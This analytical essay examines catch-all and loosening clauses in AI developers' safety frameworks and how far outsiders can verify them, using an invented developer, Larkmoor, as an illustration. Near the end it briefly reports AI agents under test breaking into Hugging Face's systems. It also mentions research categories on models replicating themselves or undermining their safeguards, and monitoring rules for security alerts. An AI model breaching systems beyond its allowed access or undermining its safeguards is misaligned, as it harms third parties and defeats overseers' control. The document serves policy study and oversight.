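# Catch-all clauses and verifiability in AI safety frameworks

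## What is a catch-all clause, and what would it mean to verify one?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it will keep catastrophic risk from its most capable models at an acceptable level. Most of its promises concern dangers the developer has identified in advance, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Some frameworks also contain a catch-all clause, which is a general duty to act on serious risk whether or not the developer has identified the danger in advance. A catch-all extends the framework to dangers nobody foresaw, but it is much harder for outsiders to check whether the developer kept this promise than one about a specific danger.

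Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that now have one. The wording has also begun to matter legally. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office, and a California law requires large developers to publish theirs.

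### The if-then form

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, find four components in a typical framework. The developer identifies ways its systems could cause a catastrophe, describes how it will test for the capabilities involved, specifies safeguards for each level of capability, and sets up oversight so that its staff follow the policy. They define a catastrophe as at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. There is no universal standard for how much risk of such an event is acceptable, so each developer decides for itself.

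The safeguards usually depend on conditional promises of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats these if-then commitments as a key part of the frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024). His "tripwire" is a model that can coach a malicious person through producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests setting the bar at a chance of success above 10 percent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If a model crosses that bar, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers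 that make up a trained model.

Published frameworks contain similar fallbacks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes one from the developer G42. Under it, the company must restrict deployment if it cannot reach the necessary level of deployment safeguards, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary level of security.

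Part of the appeal of if-then commitments is political. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who never expect them can sign the same commitment, because the second group expects it to require little more than some testing. But evaluators can't test for the danger directly, since that would involve novices making and releasing real weapons. Instead, they use laboratory tasks with a harmless organism or, more commonly, questions about biology and chemistry that are easier than the task they worry about. In practice, then, the "if" refers to a test score, which is only a proxy for the danger.

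The other weak point is the list itself, because it can include only the dangers someone has thought of. Karnofsky concedes that the ones nobody has thought of might matter more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, an early review of the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks, lists acknowledging unknown future risks as one of its criteria for a framework. A catch-all clause is one way to increase what Alaga and his colleagues call "robustness", which is how well a framework copes with changes in the risks and with failures of its own tests and safeguards.

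### The five parts of a commitment

Frantz and Siddiki (2020), in *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook*, set out a public policy method that splits a rule into an actor, an action, the object of that action, a word such as "must" or "may" that sets its force, the circumstances in which it applies, and an "or else" that attaches a sanction. If we treat the action, its object and its force together as the duty, a rule has four parts: a trigger, a duty, a responsible person and a consequence of breach. Checking a promise requires a fifth part that the grammar lacks, the evidence that keeping the promise leaves behind. Zhu's scheme, which tracks how commitments change between versions of a framework, comes closer to including this evidence because it counts disclosure as one of six ways a commitment can bind.

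An invented example makes the parts easier to see. Larkmoor is a fictional AI developer, and both of its clauses below are made up.

> **Larkmoor's listed commitment (invented).** We will run our standard biology trial on every new model. If people without laboratory training succeed in more than 10 percent of attempts using the model, the Head of Safety will withhold it from customers until an outside red team has tried for 20 working days to defeat its safeguards and failed. The Head of Safety will file the trial results and the red team's report with the board before release. If we release the model without both documents on file, we will withdraw it within 48 hours and publish a notice of the breach.

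> **Larkmoor's catch-all clause (invented).** If a model appears to pose an unacceptable risk of catastrophic harm, whether or not this framework covers that risk, we will take appropriate measures to reduce it. This duty adds to our other commitments and replaces none of them.

(A red team is a group that attacks a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

| Part | Listed commitment | Catch-all clause |
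|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Success above 10 percent in a trial that the company must run on every model | Risk that "appears" unacceptable, with no test, no number and no indication of who has to see it |
| Duty | Keep the model from customers until the red team has tried for 20 working days and failed | "Appropriate measures", which could mean a new filter or the deletion of the model |
| Responsible person | Head of Safety | "We" |
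| Evidence left behind | Trial results and the red team's report, on file with the board | None |
| Consequence of breach | Withdrawal within 48 hours and a public notice | None |

The opening sentence of the listed commitment requires Larkmoor to run the trial. Without that requirement, Larkmoor could avoid reaching the 10 percent mark by never running it. Any duty triggered by a test result needs a second duty to run the test.

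The trigger of Larkmoor's catch-all is open because knowing whether its condition holds takes a judgement about acceptable risk, and only Larkmoor has settled what counts as acceptable. By contrast, a rule with no stated condition, such as "never publish the weights", can be perfectly clear, because under Frantz and Siddiki's conventions it applies "under all conditions".

Zhu ranks commitments by the force of their verbs, with "must" and "will" at the top, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". Both of Larkmoor's clauses use "will", so the catch-all is worded as firmly as a promise can be. The problem is that what it promises is very hard to define.

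The listed commitment is precise, but its precision leaves gaps. A model that scores 8 percent in the biology trial does not trigger it, even if the model is extremely good at attacking power grids, or scored 8 percent only because the testers failed to bring out what it could really do. The catch-all covers both cases, at least as written.

### Clauses that tighten and clauses that loosen

The last sentence of Larkmoor's catch-all makes it a tightening clause, because it lets the clause add to the listed duties but not replace them. Suppose Larkmoor had written this instead: "Where we judge a model's overall risk to be acceptable, we may depart from the commitments above." That would be a loosening clause, which lets the developer relax or override a listed duty based on its general judgement. The two are easy to confuse because both refer to overall risk and rely on the developer to assess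 it, but only a loosening clause permits the developer to do less than the list requires.

Under the tightening clause, Larkmoor may release a model only if it meets the listed commitment *and* the overall risk seems acceptable. Under the loosening clause, either one is enough. If a model scores 25 percent in the biology trial and managers wrongly believe it is harmless, the loosening clause lets them release it immediately. Under the tightening clause, the listed commitment still keeps the model from customers until the red team has done its work.

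A sentence such as "We will apply whatever safeguards the overall risk calls for" tightens a framework if the listed duties still apply, and loosens it if the sentence replaces them. A reader has to ask which prevails when the general judgement conflicts with a listed duty.

Loosening clauses have a serious defence. Karnofsky suggests, in the Carnegie Endowment paper, that early voluntary commitments can contain "escape clauses" that free a developer if a less careful rival is close to building more capable models. Otherwise, a developer that holds back might let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic's first policy had roughly this kind of exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the exception could undermine the credibility of Anthropic's other commitments, because the company could invoke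 it whenever it judged another actor reckless. Zhu records similar clauses in later frameworks. OpenAI's second framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind's third allows the company to consider risk relative to competitors when making deployment decisions.

Whatever the merits of the strategic argument, the objection about credibility seems right to me as a point about checking, because every apparent breach of a listed duty now has a possible excuse. A tightening clause doesn't have this effect, so Larkmoor's listed commitment is as easy to check with the catch-all as without it.

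### Three senses of checking

Verifiability is how far an outsider with defined access can establish whether a developer kept a commitment. A journalist, a rival company or a regulator who wants to "check" Larkmoor's promises could mean any of three things, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

**Can outsiders understand the promise?** Alaga and colleagues warn that two people can read an imprecise commitment and reach different conclusions about what the developer has promised to do. A fair test is to give two readers the same facts and ask whether the duty applied. They would nearly always agree on Larkmoor's listed commitment, though they might argue about what it takes to "defeat" a safeguard. They could disagree on the catch-all because it depends on what counts as "unacceptable" or "appropriate", and on whether anything "appeared" to anyone.

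In practice, listed commitments are often hard to verify too, because they can name a danger and still be nearly as vague as a catch-all. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that Anthropic's early threshold depended on whether a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, but did not define a substantial increase. Zhu found that Google DeepMind removed the number from one of its thresholds when revising it. The earlier version covered a model that substantially sped up AI research, "e.g. 2x" relative to 2020–2024 rates, while the revised version covered one that substantially sped it up relative to "historical rates".

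**Can they see what the company did?** This depends on access more than on wording. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, look at how independent reviewers could establish whether a developer follows its own framework. They sort the evidence into four tiers:

- structural sources, such as organisation charts, board minutes and public statements
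- procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails
- operational sources, such as staff interviews and observation of work as it happens
- technical sources, such as evaluation results and system logs

From public statements alone, an outsider could see that Larkmoor had released a model but not what the model scored in the biology trial. A reviewer with access to the board's files could check whether they contain the two documents that the listed commitment requires. For the catch-all, there is no particular document to look for. If a year passes with no sign of "appropriate measures", the files might look the same whether nobody noticed an unacceptable risk or somebody did and the company carried on regardless.

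**Can they prove a breach to a third party?** A reviewer may know of a breach but be unable to prove it to anyone else, for example because she learned of it from logs she has promised to keep confidential, or from a worried employee who will not repeat the story. Homewood and colleagues expect some staff to withhold information even from the reviewer, for fear of retaliation or of breaking a confidentiality agreement.

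Proof also requires a standard that the accused company cannot reinterpret afterwards. Homewood and colleagues describe one method, which turns each commitment into an objective and then into controls, concrete measures that a reviewer can mark "yes" or "no". Their mock example starts from the objective that a safety case stays accurate after the model's release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given setting. The controls include two designated monitors and a quarterly review of the threats. If the spring review never took place, the reviewer marks "no", and the company would find that hard to dispute. A "yes" on every control establishes procedural compliance, meaning that the company took the required steps, but the argument in the safety case could still be wrong.

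Some commitments are hard to treat this way. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which the company satisfies whether or not it consults anyone. They expect that reviewers will sometimes have to report that they cannot determine compliance, and that reviews of very vague commitments could become box-ticking.

Larkmoor's catch-all is a slightly different hard case because the company *could* break it. To prove that it had, an accuser would need to show that the risk was unacceptable, that it appeared so at the time, and that Larkmoor's measures were not appropriate. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which assesses whether a company did what it promised, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risk. The catch-all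 blurs this distinction, because a reviewer cannot tell whether Larkmoor took "appropriate measures" without deciding which measures would have been adequate.

The two Larkmoor clauses don't show that widening a framework's reach always makes it harder to check, because they differ in more than reach. A company can cover unknown dangers and still write "the Head of Safety" instead of "we", record the risks it considered and dismissed, and say what happens after a breach. Leaving these out is a drafting choice. "Harder to check" could also mean either that the framework now contains a promise outsiders cannot check, or that they can check fewer of its promises than before. A tightening clause on its own causes only the first. The problem with the trigger is harder to attribute to drafting, because a duty to act on dangers that nobody has described cannot include a description of them. How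 much an outsider can verify without that description is an open question.

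## Which general duties have AI developers written into their frameworks?

The general language in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks mostly commits the companies to study a danger, explain it or consider acting on it. Neither company currently makes a promise as general as Larkmoor's, which was to reduce any catastrophic risk that appears unacceptable. Their firmest duties, such as halting development, apply only to the dangers they list. Several frameworks also contain clauses that loosen the developer's commitments, and most of these clauses depend on what competitors do.

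### The Seoul commitment

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. These commitments are the closest thing developers have to a shared general duty. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

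This commitment is a catch-all in some respects. It applies whichever safeguard fails and to any kind of severe risk for which the company has set a threshold. It also makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and has to do so in advance. Suppose Larkmoor signed the commitments and set a threshold only for biological weapons. If its next model turned out to be extremely good at attacking power grids, the model would exceed no threshold, and Larkmoor could release it without violating the commitments.

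A company could close this gap by setting a threshold for its total risk, such as a maximum yearly probability of causing any catastrophe. Developers have mostly set thresholds for particular capabilities instead, so what the Seoul promise covers depends on each developer's framework.

### Anthropic's duty to pause, and what replaced it

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in May 2025. Its opening pages describe the policy as a promise to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Read alone, this promise is a catch-all because it covers every route to catastrophe.

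The procedures that follow cover only two areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the automation of AI research. If a model crossed a threshold in either area, or if Anthropic could not show that it fell short of one, the company had to apply stronger safeguards. If it could not do so immediately, it had to find interim measures that were just as protective. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. Anthropic also promised that if a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed stronger security, the company would pause training until that security was in place.

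The pause was therefore a listed commitment. A model with a dangerous capability outside the two areas would not have triggered it.

One provision in version 2.2 came close to being a tightening catch-all. Before Anthropic could conclude that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to make a "compelling case" that it was not overlooking any threat model (a specific way an AI system could cause harm) that carried substantial risk. Otherwise, it had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company, since failing to look for dangers would lead to stricter safeguards. But Anthropic had to make the case "for each capability threshold", which most naturally means that it had to consider overlooked ways of making a biological weapon, for example, but not overlooked kinds of catastrophe.

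Anthropic committed to less for other dangers. It kept a separate list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and the only entry was cyber operations. It promised to consult experts and to test models for these capabilities before or after release. It also acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models, but decided it did not understand them well enough to include them in its commitments.

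In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In version 3.0 (2026), the company separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It gave much the same reason that Karnofsky gave for escape clauses, that if one developer pauses alone, less careful ones may set the pace.

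The duty to pause became a duty to delay, which Anthropic placed in an appendix on competitors. It applies in two scenarios:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
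- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own efforts to reduce risk are at least as good as theirs.

In a third scenario, a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not promise any delay.

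"Highly capable" here refers to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. A model that was dangerous only because it could help make biological weapons would not trigger a delay under the appendix, although Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against that danger.

Anthropic has since changed the definition twice. Under version 3.0, a model met it if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that this meant doubling progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, added that a model has not crossed this part of the threshold if AI tools are making progress much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress is steady or slowing. These clarifications are reasonable, but the duty to delay depends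 on the definition, so each revision can change when the duty applies.

Version 3.1 also added the current policy's broadest sentence about pausing. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, even in cases that the appendix does not cover. The sentence covers any danger, but it commits the company only to considering a pause. In Zhu's ranking of verbs, "consider" is near the bottom, alongside "may". Anthropic (2026) explained in its notes on the update that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as it had been under version 3.0.

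An outsider would find it difficult to tell when Anthropic is using this freedom. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that cites TechCrunch, Anthropic decided to delay the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents. The delay could be a cautious pause, or it could have another explanation.

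Anthropic's policy now covers dangers outside the named ones mainly through a duty to explain. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that sets out how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess, how high it thinks the overall risk is, and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, so a new danger could appear in a report, but the policy doesn't specify what the company must do if one does.

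This matters more than it did under version 2.2 because version 3.4 omits some previously named dangers. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and cyber operations no longer have entries.

### OpenAI's list and how it grows

OpenAI at first took a different approach to unknown dangers, a duty to search for them. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) called its list of risk categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a workstream to look for new ones. This covered unlisted dangers indirectly, since OpenAI could add a category for any danger it found, and the framework's thresholds and safeguards would then apply.

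The current version is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 2025. When the company announced it, in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised a "sharper focus" on the risks that matter most. It now decides which capabilities to track through a "holistic risk assessment", and a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
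- OpenAI can measure the capability with tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
- The harm would be severe, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in the sense that nobody could cause it in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

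Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The second criterion is hard to apply to unforeseen dangers, because nobody is likely to know how to measure them yet. OpenAI can instead make such a danger a "Research Category" and promise to study how the harm could happen, develop better tests, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. Current Research Categories include a model's ability to replicate itself and survive without human help, and its ability to undermine the safeguards placed on it. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this group, partly because it could not fully study them without classified information.

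OpenAI's framework requires a stronger response for some Research Categories. For instance, if a model is already dangerous in a tracked area and can also undermine its safeguards, OpenAI's case for those safeguards has to hold up despite this ability. But OpenAI has no general duty to contain a danger it has recognised. Where the company finds that a capability presents "a real risk of severe harm", it "may decide to monitor it". Larkmoor's catch-all at least requires Larkmoor to reduce the risk.

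The criteria can also remove dangers from the list. The 2023 version tracked persuasion, but OpenAI decided in 2025 that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed a society-wide response. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the need for a wider response did not excuse OpenAI from responding itself. He pointed out that the old framework's highest threshold described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief, and the current framework has no threshold for that ability.

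The framework's firmest duty applies to the risks it lists. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in a tracked area, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. At the lower "High" level, it must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, praises the 2025 version for its clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but complains that it sets no level of assurance for the safeguards and therefore "isn't much of a commitment". This is a fair criticism of "sufficiently minimize", which is nearly as open as Larkmoor's "appropriate measures" even though the danger is named, but it seems too harsh on the framework as a whole, since "halt" is a clear instruction.

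### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its current framework and that it "will evolve" the document. Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

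OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the start of December 2026, so there is no new wording to compare. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described the company as "working on a framework" to codify its new practices. In a separate document from May, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document is not the new version either, and it calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks.

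In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and its link for the framework went to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI may still have met its duty to halt. The duty ends when the company has "specified" adequate safeguards, and the framework does not require it to specify them in any particular place, so a blog post might be enough.

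Some practices OpenAI has described since August look more like general duties than anything in the framework does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, explains that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches the public. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access, a question that doesn't depend on a list of dangers.

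The August post gives a more precise example. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule sets a deadline and a default, and it applies regardless of the model's goal.

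These describe what OpenAI currently does, however, and the company can change them without issuing a new version of its framework. They also leave some responsibilities vague. In November, OpenAI wrote only that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of senior staff, "may" review its decisions about whether the protections are sufficient.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and G42

Other developers also attach their main duties to a list, although they build it differently. Google DeepMind's third framework, from September 2025, uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could, without further safeguards, cause severe harm in a particular area. When a model reaches one, the company assesses whether its safeguards make the risk acceptable. A danger with no capability level falls outside this process.

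Meta's framework of February 2025 starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. Under the framework, Meta stops developing a model if it would uniquely enable someone to bring about one of these outcomes and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Starting with outcomes makes the list a bit more robust, because it covers unexpected capabilities too, but only if they lead to a catastrophe that Meta has listed.

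xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 comes closer to a tightening catch-all. It includes steps for responding to an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, one of which is to shut down a system temporarily if running it would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. The trigger doesn't name a capability, so it could cover a danger that nobody had predicted. But it is a plan for emergencies. It would do little about a risk that built up slowly, or one that xAI noticed only after the damage was done.

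Stelling and colleagues quote G42's commitment to pause development when its security falls short, whatever the reason, including reasons nobody anticipated. But how much security G42 needs depends on which capabilities it has decided to worry about.

### Competitors and the last word

Clauses about competitors are the most explicit loosening clauses, and they differ in how much a company must show before it can use them. Under a footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The footnote did not set a minimum for Anthropic's lowered safeguards.

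OpenAI's equivalent is stricter. Before adjusting its safeguards, the company must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

However, when the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient under the same document, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A careless competitor could therefore affect the group's judgement even if OpenAI never invoked the clause on competitors, and a public acknowledgement is required only when OpenAI invokes that clause. The competitor clause in Google DeepMind's third framework seems to work similarly.

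Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, goes further by making the duty to delay conditional on the state of its competitors. Under the old footnote, the duty applied unless Anthropic decided that a rival's behaviour justified an exception. Now it applies only once Anthropic has good evidence that it is well ahead, or that all its relevant competitors are careful. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell. If it is unsure, or if even one careless competitor is close behind, the appendix does not require a delay.

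This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, which has no such condition. Anthropic stated in version 2.2 of its policy that the policy helped satisfy the Seoul commitments, but version 3.4 does not mention them. Anthropic could reply that signatories choose their own thresholds, and that the thresholds in its current policy are partly recommendations for the industry.

If a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. The company must also publish what it knows about its competitors and how this affected its assessment.

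OpenAI has proposed a different solution, holding every developer to the same rules. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a post in which the company's chief executive and president call for common standards that would require each developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. This would weaken competition as an excuse for lower safeguards, but InfoCom notes that the proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

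The people who apply a framework can also loosen it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but leadership can reject them, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The main texts do not expressly allow these leaders to waive a listed duty. But if a duty is to make risk "sufficiently" small, whoever decides what is sufficient also decides how much of the remaining risk to accept. Anthropic is more open about this than it used to be, since its Risk Reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

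### The clauses side by side

Quotation marks show the developer's own words. The last column shows whether each clause tightens or loosens the framework.

| Source and date | Trigger | Duty or permission | Who decides | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Severe risk that the company cannot keep below its own thresholds | Do not develop or deploy the model | The company | Tightens, where a threshold exists |
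| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | No "compelling case" that it has considered every substantial threat | Treat the model as having crossed the threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Tightens, probably only within listed areas |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | A competitor's actions "pose a serious risk for the world" | "Might decide to lower" required safeguards | "We" | Loosens |
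| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | "Even in cases not covered below" | "Strongly consider pausing" | "We" | Tightens, but requires no action |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until there is a strong argument for safety | "We" | Tightens, while the lead lasts |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | "A real risk of severe harm" | "May decide to monitor it" | "We" | Tightens, but only if OpenAI chooses |
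| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | A competitor releases a dangerous system without "comparable safeguards" | "Could adjust" its own safeguards, on three conditions | "We" | Loosens |
| Google DeepMind, third framework, September 2025 | A decision about deployment | May consider risk relative to competitors | The company | Loosens |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model would uniquely enable a listed catastrophe, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development | The company | Tightens, for listed outcomes |
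| xAI, August 2025 | Imminent threat of a significantly harmful event | Steps that include a temporary shutdown | The company | Tightens, in emergencies |

All of these clauses rely on the developer's own judgement of whether the trigger has occurred. Words such as "real", "serious" and "clear" indicate roughly what the company is worried about, but two readers with the same facts are unlikely to agree on whether they apply. The duties are more varied. "Halt" and "delay" are fairly easy to understand, while "consider" and "monitor" require so little that it is hard to imagine how a company could break them.

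Of the five parts of a commitment, developers most often leave out the consequence of a breach. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to investigate reports of noncompliance and take "appropriate" corrective action, but neither attaches a specific penalty to any of the clauses in the table. Developers often omit the responsible person too. Both companies specify who approves a risk assessment, but say much less about who has to notice a danger that nobody has assessed.

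That second omission may be more serious, because a general duty to act has no effect if nobody is looking for new risks. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework had a workstream for finding new categories of risk, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to make a case that it had not overlooked a substantial threat. In the current versions, OpenAI promises to review its categories periodically or when it learns something significant, and Anthropic promises to explain how it chooses which risks to assess.

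## What does a catch-all clause add when a danger is not on the list?

A catch-all clause reduces risk only if the developer notices a danger missing from its list and then acts on it. In 2026, developers had more trouble noticing than acting. OpenAI and Anthropic each overlooked signs of trouble for weeks or months, but paused a good deal of work once they understood what had happened, mostly without citing any clause of their frameworks. The pauses are therefore evidence that developers sometimes act on general judgement, but weaker evidence that a written general duty makes them do so.

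### Three ways a list can fail

A list of dangers fails most obviously when it leaves one out because nobody named it. Google DeepMind, for example, has based its capability levels on "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Collman, Rogero and Brewer object in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the dangers people can describe in advance are neither a complete list nor a representative sample. They reviewed five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025, and the companies have since replaced most of them.

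A developer can also name a danger but misjudge how close a model is to it. A test result shows the minimum a model can do, and someone with better tools may later get more out of it. Several routes can also lead to the same harm. Collman and his colleagues suggest that practical knowledge of biology, a strong ability to learn new skills, or skill at planning and delegating could each be enough to produce an engineered pathogen. A company that tests only for knowledge of biology could miss a model that is skilled at planning and delegating.

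Finally, harm can come from a situation that the thresholds do not describe. Many safeguards apply when a company releases a model to customers, but companies also run models in training, in internal tests and in work with contractors. Biological weapons are on every major developer's list, and Anthropic has filters that block requests for help with them. But the filters did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's August 2026 Risk Report.

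### How much risk a catch-all removes

Suppose Larkmoor's models would have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the company had no framework. Suppose also that its list covers 70 percent of that risk, and that the listed safeguards stop 90 percent of what they cover. The other 30 percent of the risk comes from dangers nobody named and situations the thresholds do not describe.

| | Risk from listed dangers | Risk from everything else | Total |
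|---|---|---|---|
| No framework | 0.70% | 0.30% | 1.00% |
| List only | 0.07% | 0.30% | 0.37% |
| List, plus a catch-all that works in 40 percent of unlisted cases | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.25% |
| List, plus a catch-all that works in 5 percent of unlisted cases | 0.07% | 0.285% | 0.355% |

If the list covers a share *c* of the risk and stops a share *s* of what it covers, and the catch-all stops a share *g* of the rest, the total remaining risk is 1% × [1 − *cs* − (1 − *c*)*g*].

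With the list alone, unlisted dangers make up about four-fifths of the remaining risk, so a catch-all clause targets most of that risk. But the gain depends on *g*, the chance that Larkmoor notices an unlisted danger multiplied by the chance that it then acts effectively. With the same wording in the clause, *g* could be 40 percent if Larkmoor notices 80 percent of unlisted dangers and deals effectively with half of those, or 5 percent if it notices 10 percent and deals effectively with half.

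A weak catch-all could do harm if managers relied on it and let the list's coverage slip. With the 5 percent version, a drop in coverage from 70 to 68 percent would bring the total to 0.372 percent, slightly worse than with the original list alone. Coverage would have to fall below 46 percent to cancel the benefit of the 40 percent version.

The model leaves out the possibility that a catch-all also helps with listed dangers that the company has misjudged, which would make the clause more valuable than the table suggests. It also leaves out the possibility that a company might have dealt with some unlisted dangers without having promised anything, which would make the clause less valuable. Strictly, *g* should include only the dangers that the company would not have dealt with if the clause did not exist.

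### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, and on a more capable research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release.

The attack fell under cybersecurity, which was already on OpenAI's list. It is harder to say whether a threshold applied. Under OpenAI's framework, only a Critical rating requires safeguards during development regardless of deployment plans. If the prototype was only High, the main safeguards did not cover the situation that the attack came from, and if it was Critical, OpenAI had misjudged it.

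Outside experts leaned towards a Critical rating. In a July article for Fortune, Nolan (2026) quotes Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, who thought the models met the Critical threshold on a plain reading of the framework. But he also saw room for dispute, because one route to a Critical rating requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this case qualified. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating. In September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that it had not given the prototype that rating.

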